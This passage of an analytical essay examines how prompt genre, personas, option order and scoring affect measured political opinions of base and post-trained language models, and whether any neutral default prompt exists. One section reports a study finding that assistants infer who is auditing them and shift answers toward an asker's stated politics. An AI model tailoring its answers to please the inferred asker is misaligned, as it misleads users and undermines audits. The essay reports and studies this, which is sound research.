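The effect also varied by model, with the household objects having little influence on Mistral 7B, another post-trained model. D'Avenia and Basile call the unmodified models "base", but these had also gone through post-training. The unmodified Llama took no clear stance in about 35 percent of its replies, compared with about 5 percent for the modified version, so the researchers relied on the modified one. When the unmodified version did take a stance, the two versions got the same label only 68 percent of the time.

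### Twelve ideologies and seven assistants

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) reports that system prompts, the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation starts, explain most of the political variance in leading models. The "context" varied in the study was a persona, though this much-repeated result is easily mistaken for a finding about document format.

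The experiment used 12 personas, each a paragraph that assigned political beliefs to the model. The personas covered four political directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three strengths, from moderate to extreme. Seven post-trained models answered each of 70 political questions ten times with each persona and ten times with none, for a total of 63,700 answers. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok-4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview.

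The personas accounted for 88 percent of the variance in economic scores and 93 percent in scores on social tradition and progress. Differences between models accounted for less than 3 percent of either. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the personas' share is large partly because they designed the personas to span the political range. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 30 points across personas and 5 points across models. The variances are 900 and 25, so the personas explain 97 percent of their sum. If the personas were milder and scores varied across them by only 5 points as well, the same models would explain half.

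An earlier audit of 26 models reached the opposite result because it kept the persona fixed and varied the wording. The choice of model then explained more than 90 percent of the variance. The two results are compatible, since each percentage depends on what the researchers varied. Neither percentage measures the effect of genre. Bućan and colleagues used the same multiple-choice layout throughout, so layout can't have contributed to the variance.

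Without a persona, Qwen chose the neutral option 82 percent of the time and Gemini 6 percent. The average across all seven models was 38 percent, and it fell to 2 percent under the most extreme left-wing persona. Part of the personas' effect was therefore to change how often the assistant took a side.

### Why base models might appear unaffected

In the census study, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried eight prompt styles on base models and reached the same conclusions with each. The Psych-201 study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, likewise found that base models kept their advantage when the format changed, though the models were predicting behavior rather than opinions.

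Model size probably doesn't explain the contrast. Some of the post-trained models that shifted had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the census study tested base models of similar size. The subject of the questions is a more likely explanation, since changing the document should be less likely to alter the answer to a census question than to one about religion. But base models' answers were also close to an even split on Pew's opinion questions in the standard layout, so the subject can't be the whole explanation.

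The difference in scoring methods could matter a great deal. Kovač and colleagues recorded only the most likely answer, while the census study used the probabilities of all the answers. If a change of format lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.52 to 0.48, the first method records a reversal and the second a shift of 4 percentage points. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which asked eight models with public weights political questions, warns that always taking the most likely output can exaggerate a model's sensitivity to the prompt. It found that the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answer key each significantly affected most models' scores.

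Another possibility is that lettered answers are a poor way to measure opinions in base models. In a separate test, Kovač and colleagues told models which values a respondent held extremely strongly, then measured how much higher those values scored than the rest, on a scale where 0 means no difference. GPT-3.5 scored 0.68, while LLaMA-65B, the only base model in the study, scored 0.09. If a model's choice of letter barely changes when the prompt states the respondent's values outright, a new layout is unlikely to change it much either, so a null result for layout would be uninformative. GPT-3 did respond to descriptions of voters when Argyle and colleagues compared the probabilities of candidates' names, which suggests that the problem may be the letters rather than base models in general.

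Base models' answers can also change with the subject of an earlier conversation. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested 21 models, including base ones, after short conversations about chess, grammar and other topics unrelated to values. For the base version of Llama 2 70B, the priorities expressed after different conversations correlated at only 0.17, compared with 0.47 for the chat version. Every post-trained model in this comparison was more stable than its base version, though the base model Qwen-72B was fairly stable, at 0.73. A low correlation could mean that the conversation changed the model's priorities, or that its ten scores were so close together that chance decided their order.

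Averages can also hide an effect of format when answers to different questions move in opposite directions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) checked each of 24 political issues for reversals across five ways of prompting. Answers from Grok-3-mini, a post-trained model, switched sides on 5 issues, while those from a Mistral model switched on 19.

The letters and the scoring together seem the most likely explanation for most of the contrast, but the studies behind this judgment differ in many ways. A direct test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same opinion questions in the same formats, and score both by probability and by most likely answer.

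### Crossing genre with the order of the options

Such an experiment should use every combination of the things it varies. The simplest case has two genres and two orders of the options. These probabilities of a "yes" to the religion item are invented:

| | "Yes" listed first | "Yes" listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey record | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Interview | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

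The interview raises the score by 0.05 whichever option comes first. Listing "yes" first raises it by 0.30 in both documents. Now suppose that a researcher runs only two of the four versions, the survey with "yes" first and the interview with "yes" second. The apparent effect of the interview is

0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25,

which is the true genre effect of 0.05 minus the order effect of 0.30. The researcher would report that interviews make the model much less favorable to the decline of organized religion, when they make it slightly more so. Choosing the other two versions would give 0.75 − 0.40 = +0.35, which has the right sign and is seven times too large.

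The full table can also show that genre changes the label bias. If the interview scores were 0.65 and 0.55, their average would still be 0.60, but the effect of order would be 0.10, down from 0.30 in the survey. The interview would then lower the score when "yes" came first and raise it when "yes" came second, so a single genre effect of 0.05 would not be accurate for either order.

The experiment should vary wording and persona along with genre. Four genres, two wordings, two orders and three personas (none, a weekly churchgoer and a lifelong atheist) make 48 versions of each question. The facts about each persona have to be the same in every genre, whether they appear as an earlier answer in the survey, an earlier turn in the interview or an earlier comment in the thread. An exam paper has no natural place to mention a candidate's churchgoing, so some versions will always look strange.

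Because forum posts don't normally have lettered options, one solution is to run two experiments. The first would compare surveys, exams and interviews, all with the same options. The second would compare all four genres without options, sampling free text and classifying it the same way for each. This separates the effect of genre from that of response format, which can be large. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) reports that a purely numerical answer scale reversed a simulated political divide in Chile. Labelling the two ends of the scale with words moved the divide back towards the human pattern. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the scale caused every difference, because the researchers chose the model for this check after seeing the original result.

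### Several templates for each genre

The score from a single interview prompt may reflect details such as the word "Respondent", a blank line or the reporter's politeness, rather than the interview genre as a whole. A sound experiment therefore needs several templates for each genre, with different layouts and introductions. Suppose that after averaging over both option orders, three survey templates score 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and three interview templates score 0.56, 0.60 and 0.64. The genre averages differ by 0.05, but the lowest and highest survey scores differ by 0.10.

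The standard deviations are 0.05 among the survey templates and 0.04 among the interview templates, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.05²/3 + 0.04²/3) ≈ 0.037.

A difference of 0.05 is only 1.4 times the standard error, so it could easily be due to which templates the researcher happened to write. With 12 templates per genre and the same spread, the standard error would fall to about 0.018, and a difference of 0.05 would be much harder to dismiss. Running the original six templates thousands of times wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same six documents more precisely.

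D’Avenia and Basile used a statistical model that takes this variation into account. In outline, it is

score = baseline + effect of the context + effect of the phrasing + effect of the added pressure + noise.

The study treats its ten phrasings as a sample of the many possible ones. Scores on the economic scale had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across phrasings, so the 1.19-point shift from the paragraph about tables was larger than the typical effect of changing the phrasing. The study could combine every paragraph with every phrasing. Genre is harder to test because a survey template can't also be an interview template, so the difference between genres has to be distinguished from the variation among templates within each genre.

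In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh list the prompts a researcher could reasonably defend and measure how much each choice, such as the model, the persona or the framing, contributes to the variation in the answers. Their grid has 2,592 combinations across six models, and they apply the method to three questions from the 2024 American election study. Publishing the whole grid makes it harder to pick the prompt that gives the most striking result.

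The results for each cell should also include the total probability on valid answers before renormalizing, since scores of 0.55 and 0.60 are not comparable if that total is 0.90 in one genre and 0.05 in the other. The experiment also needs a check that it can detect an effect, and the churchgoer and atheist personas can provide one. If the model gives the same answer for both, finding no genre effect is only weak evidence that genre doesn't matter.

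Researchers should report the change for each question as well as the average. Averaging the sizes of the changes, ignoring direction, keeps opposite shifts from cancelling, but random variation alone makes this average greater than zero. Researchers should therefore compare it with the average change between two templates of the same genre. If moving from one survey template to another changes answers by 6 points on average, and moving from a survey to an interview changes them by 7, genre has added little.

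When several questions appear in one document, the first answer influences the next. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured this influence in 22 models, three of them base models, using pairs of yes-or-no questions such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. The main prompt asked the model to answer as an adult taking an opinion survey, and the checks used an assistant prompt and a true-or-false version. Armstrong averaged every result over both orders of the answer words. In one post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the system prompt reversed the way the network used its earlier answer. A genre could therefore change later answers without changing the first, so the experiment should ask each question both on its own and in sequence.

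The full design is practical to run. With ten templates per genre, the 48 versions of each question become 480, so 50 questions need 24,000 prompts per model. The persona tests in *Stick to your Role!* used at least 50,000. Yet no published study appears to have put the same opinion questions to current base models as a survey record, an exam, an interview and a forum thread.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) has already tried one part of the method these experiments need. It gave base models a bare interview with a question after "INTERVIEWER:", an empty turn after "PARTICIPANT:", and no answer options. In some versions, the participant had already stated a political affiliation. The researchers sampled 100 replies per question, and a judge matched each reply to one of the survey's options where it could. For Qwen3-14B Base, between 80 and 84 percent of the replies were usable. Because this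 method doesn't need lettered answer options, it would also work on a forum thread or a survey record with a blank line for the answer.

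## Whether any genre is a neutral default

To report a single score for a model, researchers have to choose a document to measure it in. If one genre were neutral, they could treat its score as the model's own position and the scores from other genres as distortions of it. Whether such a genre exists depends partly on what "neutral" means.

### Three meanings of neutral

A prompt might be neutral because it adds no information about the author. In terms of the author mix, this means

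P(z | question, genre) = P(z | question),

so each kind of author is as likely as the question alone would make them. A prompt might instead be neutral because it favors no side, making answers for and against equally probable. Or it might represent the training text fairly, giving each opinion the share it has in that text.

These meanings of neutrality can conflict. If 70 percent of the people who discuss the religion item in the training text welcome the decline, a prompt that produces a score of 0.70 represents the text fairly but favors one side. To favor neither side, a prompt would have to produce 0.50, which misrepresents the text. Either prompt could be a survey record, which gives the model a good deal of information about who is answering.

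Political philosophy has a similar problem. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and argued that no one could achieve all three together. For example, a state might not intend to weaken any religion but still run schools that make some religions harder to pass on. The three meanings of neutrality for prompts are easier to reconcile, because one prompt might satisfy them all if the training text happened to be evenly divided, though researchers can't count on that.

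Favoring no side is also hard because moderate views are political positions too, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. For example, "Neither good nor bad" was the most common answer to Pew's religion item, so a prompt that pushed every model towards it would favor the people who chose it. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so one prompt could be more neutral than another even if none is completely neutral.

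### The bare question

The obvious candidate for a neutral default is a bare question, because the researcher adds no respondent, reporter or forum. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) takes a similar approach, but its benchmark replaces questions with unfinished sentences for models to complete. The sentences are worded to avoid loaded language and moral dilemmas that hint at a correct answer. Because base models already complete text, they can take the same test as post-trained models.

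There is a mathematical argument for the bare question too. If the prompt doesn't indicate a genre, the model in effect averages over genres:

P(answer | question) = Σ_g P(g | question) × P(answer | question, g).

Here g is a genre, and the weights are the model's estimates of where such a question is likely to appear. Someone studying the training text might want this average.

Many documents where a question might appear, such as lists of essay topics, contain no answer. The model can give these documents most of the probability, yet they contribute nothing to the score, which then depends on the remaining genres. Adding an answer cue helps, but it makes exams and questionnaires more likely. Unfinished sentences are also more likely in some genres than in others. "The decline of organized religion is" could open an essay or a sermon, but people rarely answer surveys that way.

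Post-trained models can infer who is likely asking a question even when the prompt doesn't say. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave political questionnaires to six of these models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of 353 replies, often citing the multiple-choice format as the clue.

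They also tested how the models' answers changed when the asker gave an identity, using 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', as a range across the six models.

| What the asker says | Closer to Democrats (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77 |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93 |
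| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43 |

When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, no model's figure moved by more than 5 points from the first row, as would be expected if the models had already assumed a similar asker. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models predicted 75 percent of the time that an unidentified asker wanted the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that such predictions may not reflect how a model produces its answers. The progressive cue may have had a smaller effect partly because the models had less room to move in that direction.

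A base model isn't trained to please users, so this experiment doesn't show how much its answers would change. But a list of lettered options also gives a base model information about what kind of document it is completing, whether or not the researcher intended this.

### The most common genre in the training data

Another option is to base the default on the training data. If most of that data comes from one genre, that genre seems a less arbitrary choice than a researcher's preferred template.

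*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) reports that homepages, news articles and blogs make up over 65 percent of the documents in a web crawl, while conversations are scarce. Using the most common genre as the default could therefore mean putting the religion item on a plumber's homepage, where people don't normally answer such questions. The most common genre in which people answer the question would be a better choice, but finding it would take a separate count for every question.

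The result also depends on whether one counts documents, tokens or authors. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, PDFs are 9 percent of the documents but 27 percent of the tokens, because they are much longer. Tokens are the natural unit for describing what a model trains on, but estimating how many people hold a view requires counting authors, since one author may have written a thousand forum posts.

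Developers also shape the genres before training starts. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of pretraining text, tests three ways of turning Reddit's branching threads into documents. One keeps the whole thread together and indents each reply to show its place. A model trained on separate comments would have much less chance to learn how people respond to one another.

Some of the training text isn't a direct sample of what people wrote. The English web text prepared for *Nemotron-H* (2025), a family of Nvidia models, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic rephrasings. A rephrased forum post may keep its author's opinion but lose everything that made it look like a forum post. A prompt that fairly represents the training text could therefore still misrepresent the people whose writing went into it.

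### An equal average, and how the weights decide the result

Averaging over several genres avoids relying on any one of them, and weighting them equally seems even-handed. The example below uses invented probabilities that a base model answers "yes" to the religion item in each genre, with two possible sets of weights.

| Genre | Score | Equal weights | Mostly forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey record | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
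| Interview | 0.565 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Forum thread | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Exam | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Weighted average | | 0.544 | 0.634 |

The second set of weights might suit someone who believes that most written opinions about religion are on forums. Suppose the post-trained version of this model scores 0.58. With equal weights, post-training raised support for the decline of organized religion by 3.6 points. With the forum-heavy weights, it lowered support by 5.4 points. Both calculations are correct and use the same data. If the other three genres share the remaining weight equally, the measured effect changes from a rise to a fall once the forum's weight passes about 47 percent.

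Weighting genres equally does not give a neutral default, because the average depends on how the researcher divides up the genres. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages into 24 formats. It merges comment sections with discussion forums because the language models used for sorting had trouble telling them apart. If a researcher counted these as two genres, each scoring 0.67, the equally weighted average above would rise from 0.544 to 0.569. Dividing forums into three genres would raise it to 0.586, and post-training would appear to have lowered support after all. Dividing exams into school and professional ones, both scoring 0.40, would lower the original average to 0.515.

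### The best match to a survey, or to the intended use

The remaining two candidates use a standard from outside the model. One is the genre in which the model's answers come closest to human survey responses. Its advantage is that anyone can check the match, and it is the right choice for simulating a population.

Choosing the genre that best matches a survey is a poor way to find a neutral one, because a good match can be an accident. On the religion item, 34 percent of the people in Pew's survey who took a side thought the decline was good. The closest of the four invented scores is the exam's 0.40, although an exam is the least plausible place to find a cross-section of the public. The best-matching genre may also change with the model, as it did when Moon and colleagues compared life stories with plain biographies. The choice needs testing on questions that weren't used to make it, since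 picking the best match raises the score on the questions that were.

The other candidate is the genre closest to the model's intended use. If a company plans to have a base model draft forum posts, the model's answers in forum threads matter more than its answers in exams. This is the most sensible choice for someone with a particular use in mind, but it isn't neutral in any of the three senses, because it measures only what the model will do in that use. Many base models also have no single intended use, and someone studying the training text may have no use in mind.

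### The argument against any default

The failure of five candidates doesn't rule out a sixth. A more general argument does try to rule out all of them:

1. Every prompt is some kind of document.
2. Every document makes some authors more likely than others.
3. Authors differ in their opinions.
4. Therefore every prompt makes some opinions more likely than others, and no prompt reveals a position that belongs to the model alone.

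The second and third premises correspond to the two factors in Kang's formula, the probability of each kind of author and what that author would write. Kovač and colleagues similarly conclude that it is "impossible to use an LLM without inducing a perspective". They note that even the choice of language affects the cultural values a model expresses.

An empty prompt may be an exception to the first premise. A researcher could have a base model write documents without any prompt text and collect the opinions they contained about the decline of organized religion. This would add no information about the author, and it would sample the training text about as fairly as the model can. But it would be impractical, because if one document in a million discussed the subject, collecting 400 opinions would take about 400 million documents. It would also leave out people who have a view but only give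 it when asked, since every writer in the sample would have raised the subject themselves.

The second and third premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow from them. If each kind of author answers the same way in two genres, g and h, the difference between the scores is

Σ_z [P(z | question, g) − P(z | question, h)] × P(yes | question, z).

The differences in brackets add up to zero, so if every kind of author is equally likely to say yes, the whole sum is zero too, however much the mix of authors changes. For the sum to be nonzero, the third premise has to hold for the particular question, and the changes must not cancel out.

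The first reply is that answers to some questions may barely change with genre. In the earlier invented example, changing the mix of authors from the survey's to the forum's raised the result for the religion item from 0.54 to 0.67. Suppose the same ordinary respondents, supporters and opponents are asked whether hospitals should be clean, and say yes with probabilities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.95. The survey's mix gives 0.970 and the forum's gives 0.978, so any genre would do for a question like this. But a researcher has to measure several genres to find out which questions are stable. A default would be most useful for questions that divide people, and those are the least likely to be stable.

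The other reply is that a convention can be useful without being neutral. Greenwich is at zero longitude only by convention, but maps work because everyone measures from the same line. If all laboratories used the same survey record, wording and scoring, their results would at least be comparable.

Using the survey record as the default genre differs from using Greenwich as the prime meridian, because the choice of genre can change how models compare. Moving the meridian would change every longitude by the same amount and leave the distances between cities unchanged. Moving from surveys to forums might raise one model's score by 13 points and another's by 2, which could reverse their ranking. A shared convention makes a comparison repeatable, but it doesn't ensure that the result holds in other genres.

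### Whether people are any different

Human surveys have no neutral way of asking either, but few people would conclude from this that respondents have no opinions. Interviewers affect the answers, and earlier questions can have a large influence too. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a Cold War experiment in which 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73 percent among those first asked about letting American reporters into Russia.

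People are probably treated more generously because the same person answers however the question is asked. Someone who fills in a form on Monday and talks to an interviewer on Tuesday is still one person with one set of memories, whereas a base model given a different document may write as a different author.

How much this matters depends on whether people already have stable attitudes when they are asked. On the traditional view they do, and surveys measure those attitudes with some error. Zaller and Feldman argue that most people instead have conflicting considerations, meaning reasons to favor one side or the other. They answer from whichever ones come to mind, and the questionnaire influences which ones do. In two interviews six months apart, only 45 to 55 percent of people gave the same answer to a typical question, when about 30 percent would have by chance.

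An earlier paper, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), gives more direct evidence of conflict. Zaller and Feldman interviewed people twice, about a month apart, and had them discuss policy questions in their own words. Across the two interviews, about two thirds gave at least one reason on each side of an issue.

Psychologists have also divided answering into steps. In a widely used model by Tourangeau and colleagues, people interpret the question, retrieve relevant information, form a judgment and fit it to the available answers. How a question is asked can affect every step. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* by asking 2,243 people about immigration and tariffs. People who picked an answer and then explained it to an AI interviewer gave more extreme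 answers when asked the same question again. The researchers see no clear way to decide whether the quick answer or the considered one is the "true" attitude.

On this theory, a person is rather like a base model, in that both have material that could support different answers, and the situation changes which part of it they use. But a person's material comes from one life. A lapsed Catholic may waver between affection for the Church and resentment of it, but is unlikely to answer as a bishop in one interview and a militant atheist in the next, whereas a base model can.

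The rival theory holds that people have stable attitudes underneath the noise, so averaging over many ways of asking should bring a researcher closer to them. Averaging a base model's answers over many genres, by contrast, gives only a number that depends on how the genres are weighted. Zaller later moved a little toward the rival theory in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*. He still defended the idea that people sample from their considerations, but conceded that his work had understated opinions that people may be unable to express in a survey.

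Persistence therefore gives us a reason to look for a single answer from a person, because the same person eventually has to decide whether to go to church or how to vote. That reason doesn't apply to a base model, which has no such decision to make. Even for people, persistence doesn't make any one way of asking neutral.

Survey researchers often deal with the problem by convention, for example by keeping the order of questions the same from year to year. Zaller and Feldman dismiss this as merely keeping the problem from becoming conspicuous. Such conventions still let researchers measure change over time, which is also the best use for a convention with language models.

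### A "neutrally framed prompt" in practice

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of such a convention. The researchers trained models to favor one side of a disagreement about values, such as individual choice versus group loyalty. They then measured how far each model's default behavior had shifted and whether it could still argue the other side when told to. They define default behavior as a model's responses to a "neutrally framed prompt" that specifies no perspective and no earlier conversation.

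The prompt is itself a questionnaire. It instructs the model to answer questions about cultural values from "the perspective you would normally take", without assuming a nationality, demographic identity or biography. The multiple-choice version then gives two lettered options and ends with "Answer:".

Telling a model not to assume a nationality removes any explicit persona, but the document still has a genre. The instruction also only makes sense if the model has a perspective it normally takes. That is reasonable for an assistant, which developers have trained to play one character. In a base model's document, "you" would be whoever is filling in the questionnaire. Pollsters don't usually tell human respondents not to assume a nationality, so the instruction may well suggest that the respondent is an AI.

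Dierking and colleagues use "base model" to mean each model before their own training, but at least one of the three, GPT-4.1 mini, had already gone through post-training. It also wasn't politically neutral before their training. On 374 political questions from Pew, the model chose the position of very liberal Democrats over that of very conservative Republicans 82 percent of the time. On 50 questions about religion, however, it divided almost evenly between the positions of atheists and Protestants.

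None of this undermines the study's main finding, which is about change during training. The researchers used the same prompts throughout, averaged over both orders of the options, and found that the favored side soon won on nearly every multiple-choice question about cultural values. A shift that large can still show up with a slanted prompt. They also say that their claims don't extend to cultural behavior outside the benchmark.

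The response format affected how much of its ability to express an opposing view a model seemed to have lost. Late in training, a version of Llama 3.1 almost never picked the opposing side's letter, even when told to take that side. When it wrote freely under a similar instruction, its answers still leaned towards the requested side, averaging 4.89 on a scale where 4 was balanced and 7 was full agreement. Someone who saw only the letters would have concluded that the model could no longer express the opposing view.

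### Reporting a profile

If no genre is neutral, researchers can report a model's score in each genre. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend something similar for different askers, describing political bias as a "response profile" rather than a fixed point. Kovač and colleagues call for benchmarks that ask the same questions from many perspectives.

A profile would resolve the disagreement over the invented score of 0.58. Suppose the post-trained model scores 0.58 in all four genres. That is 18 points higher than the base model in the exam, 4 points higher in the survey record, 1.5 points higher in the interview and 9 points lower in the forum. Post-training has removed the differences between genres. This result is more interesting than either the rise or the fall, and it isn't visible in either average. For the same reason, a researcher who wants to draw conclusions beyond surveys and assistant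 dialogues has to add columns to the two-by-two comparison of base and post-trained models.

Separate scores for four genres are harder to remember than a single score, and they may not put two models in a clear order. Fisher and colleagues describe the same trade-off between fairness and clarity in chatbots' answers to political questions, where presenting every reasonable view can overwhelm the reader. Using more genres also produces more chance results. With 50 questions in four genres there are 200 comparisons, and about 10 would pass the usual 5 percent test of significance even if post-training had changed nothing. The profile still depends on which genres the researcher thought to include.

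A short version such as "0.54 in survey records, and between 0.40 and 0.67 across four genres" can keep most of the benefit. If an appendix lists the four scores, readers who prefer different weights can calculate their own average.
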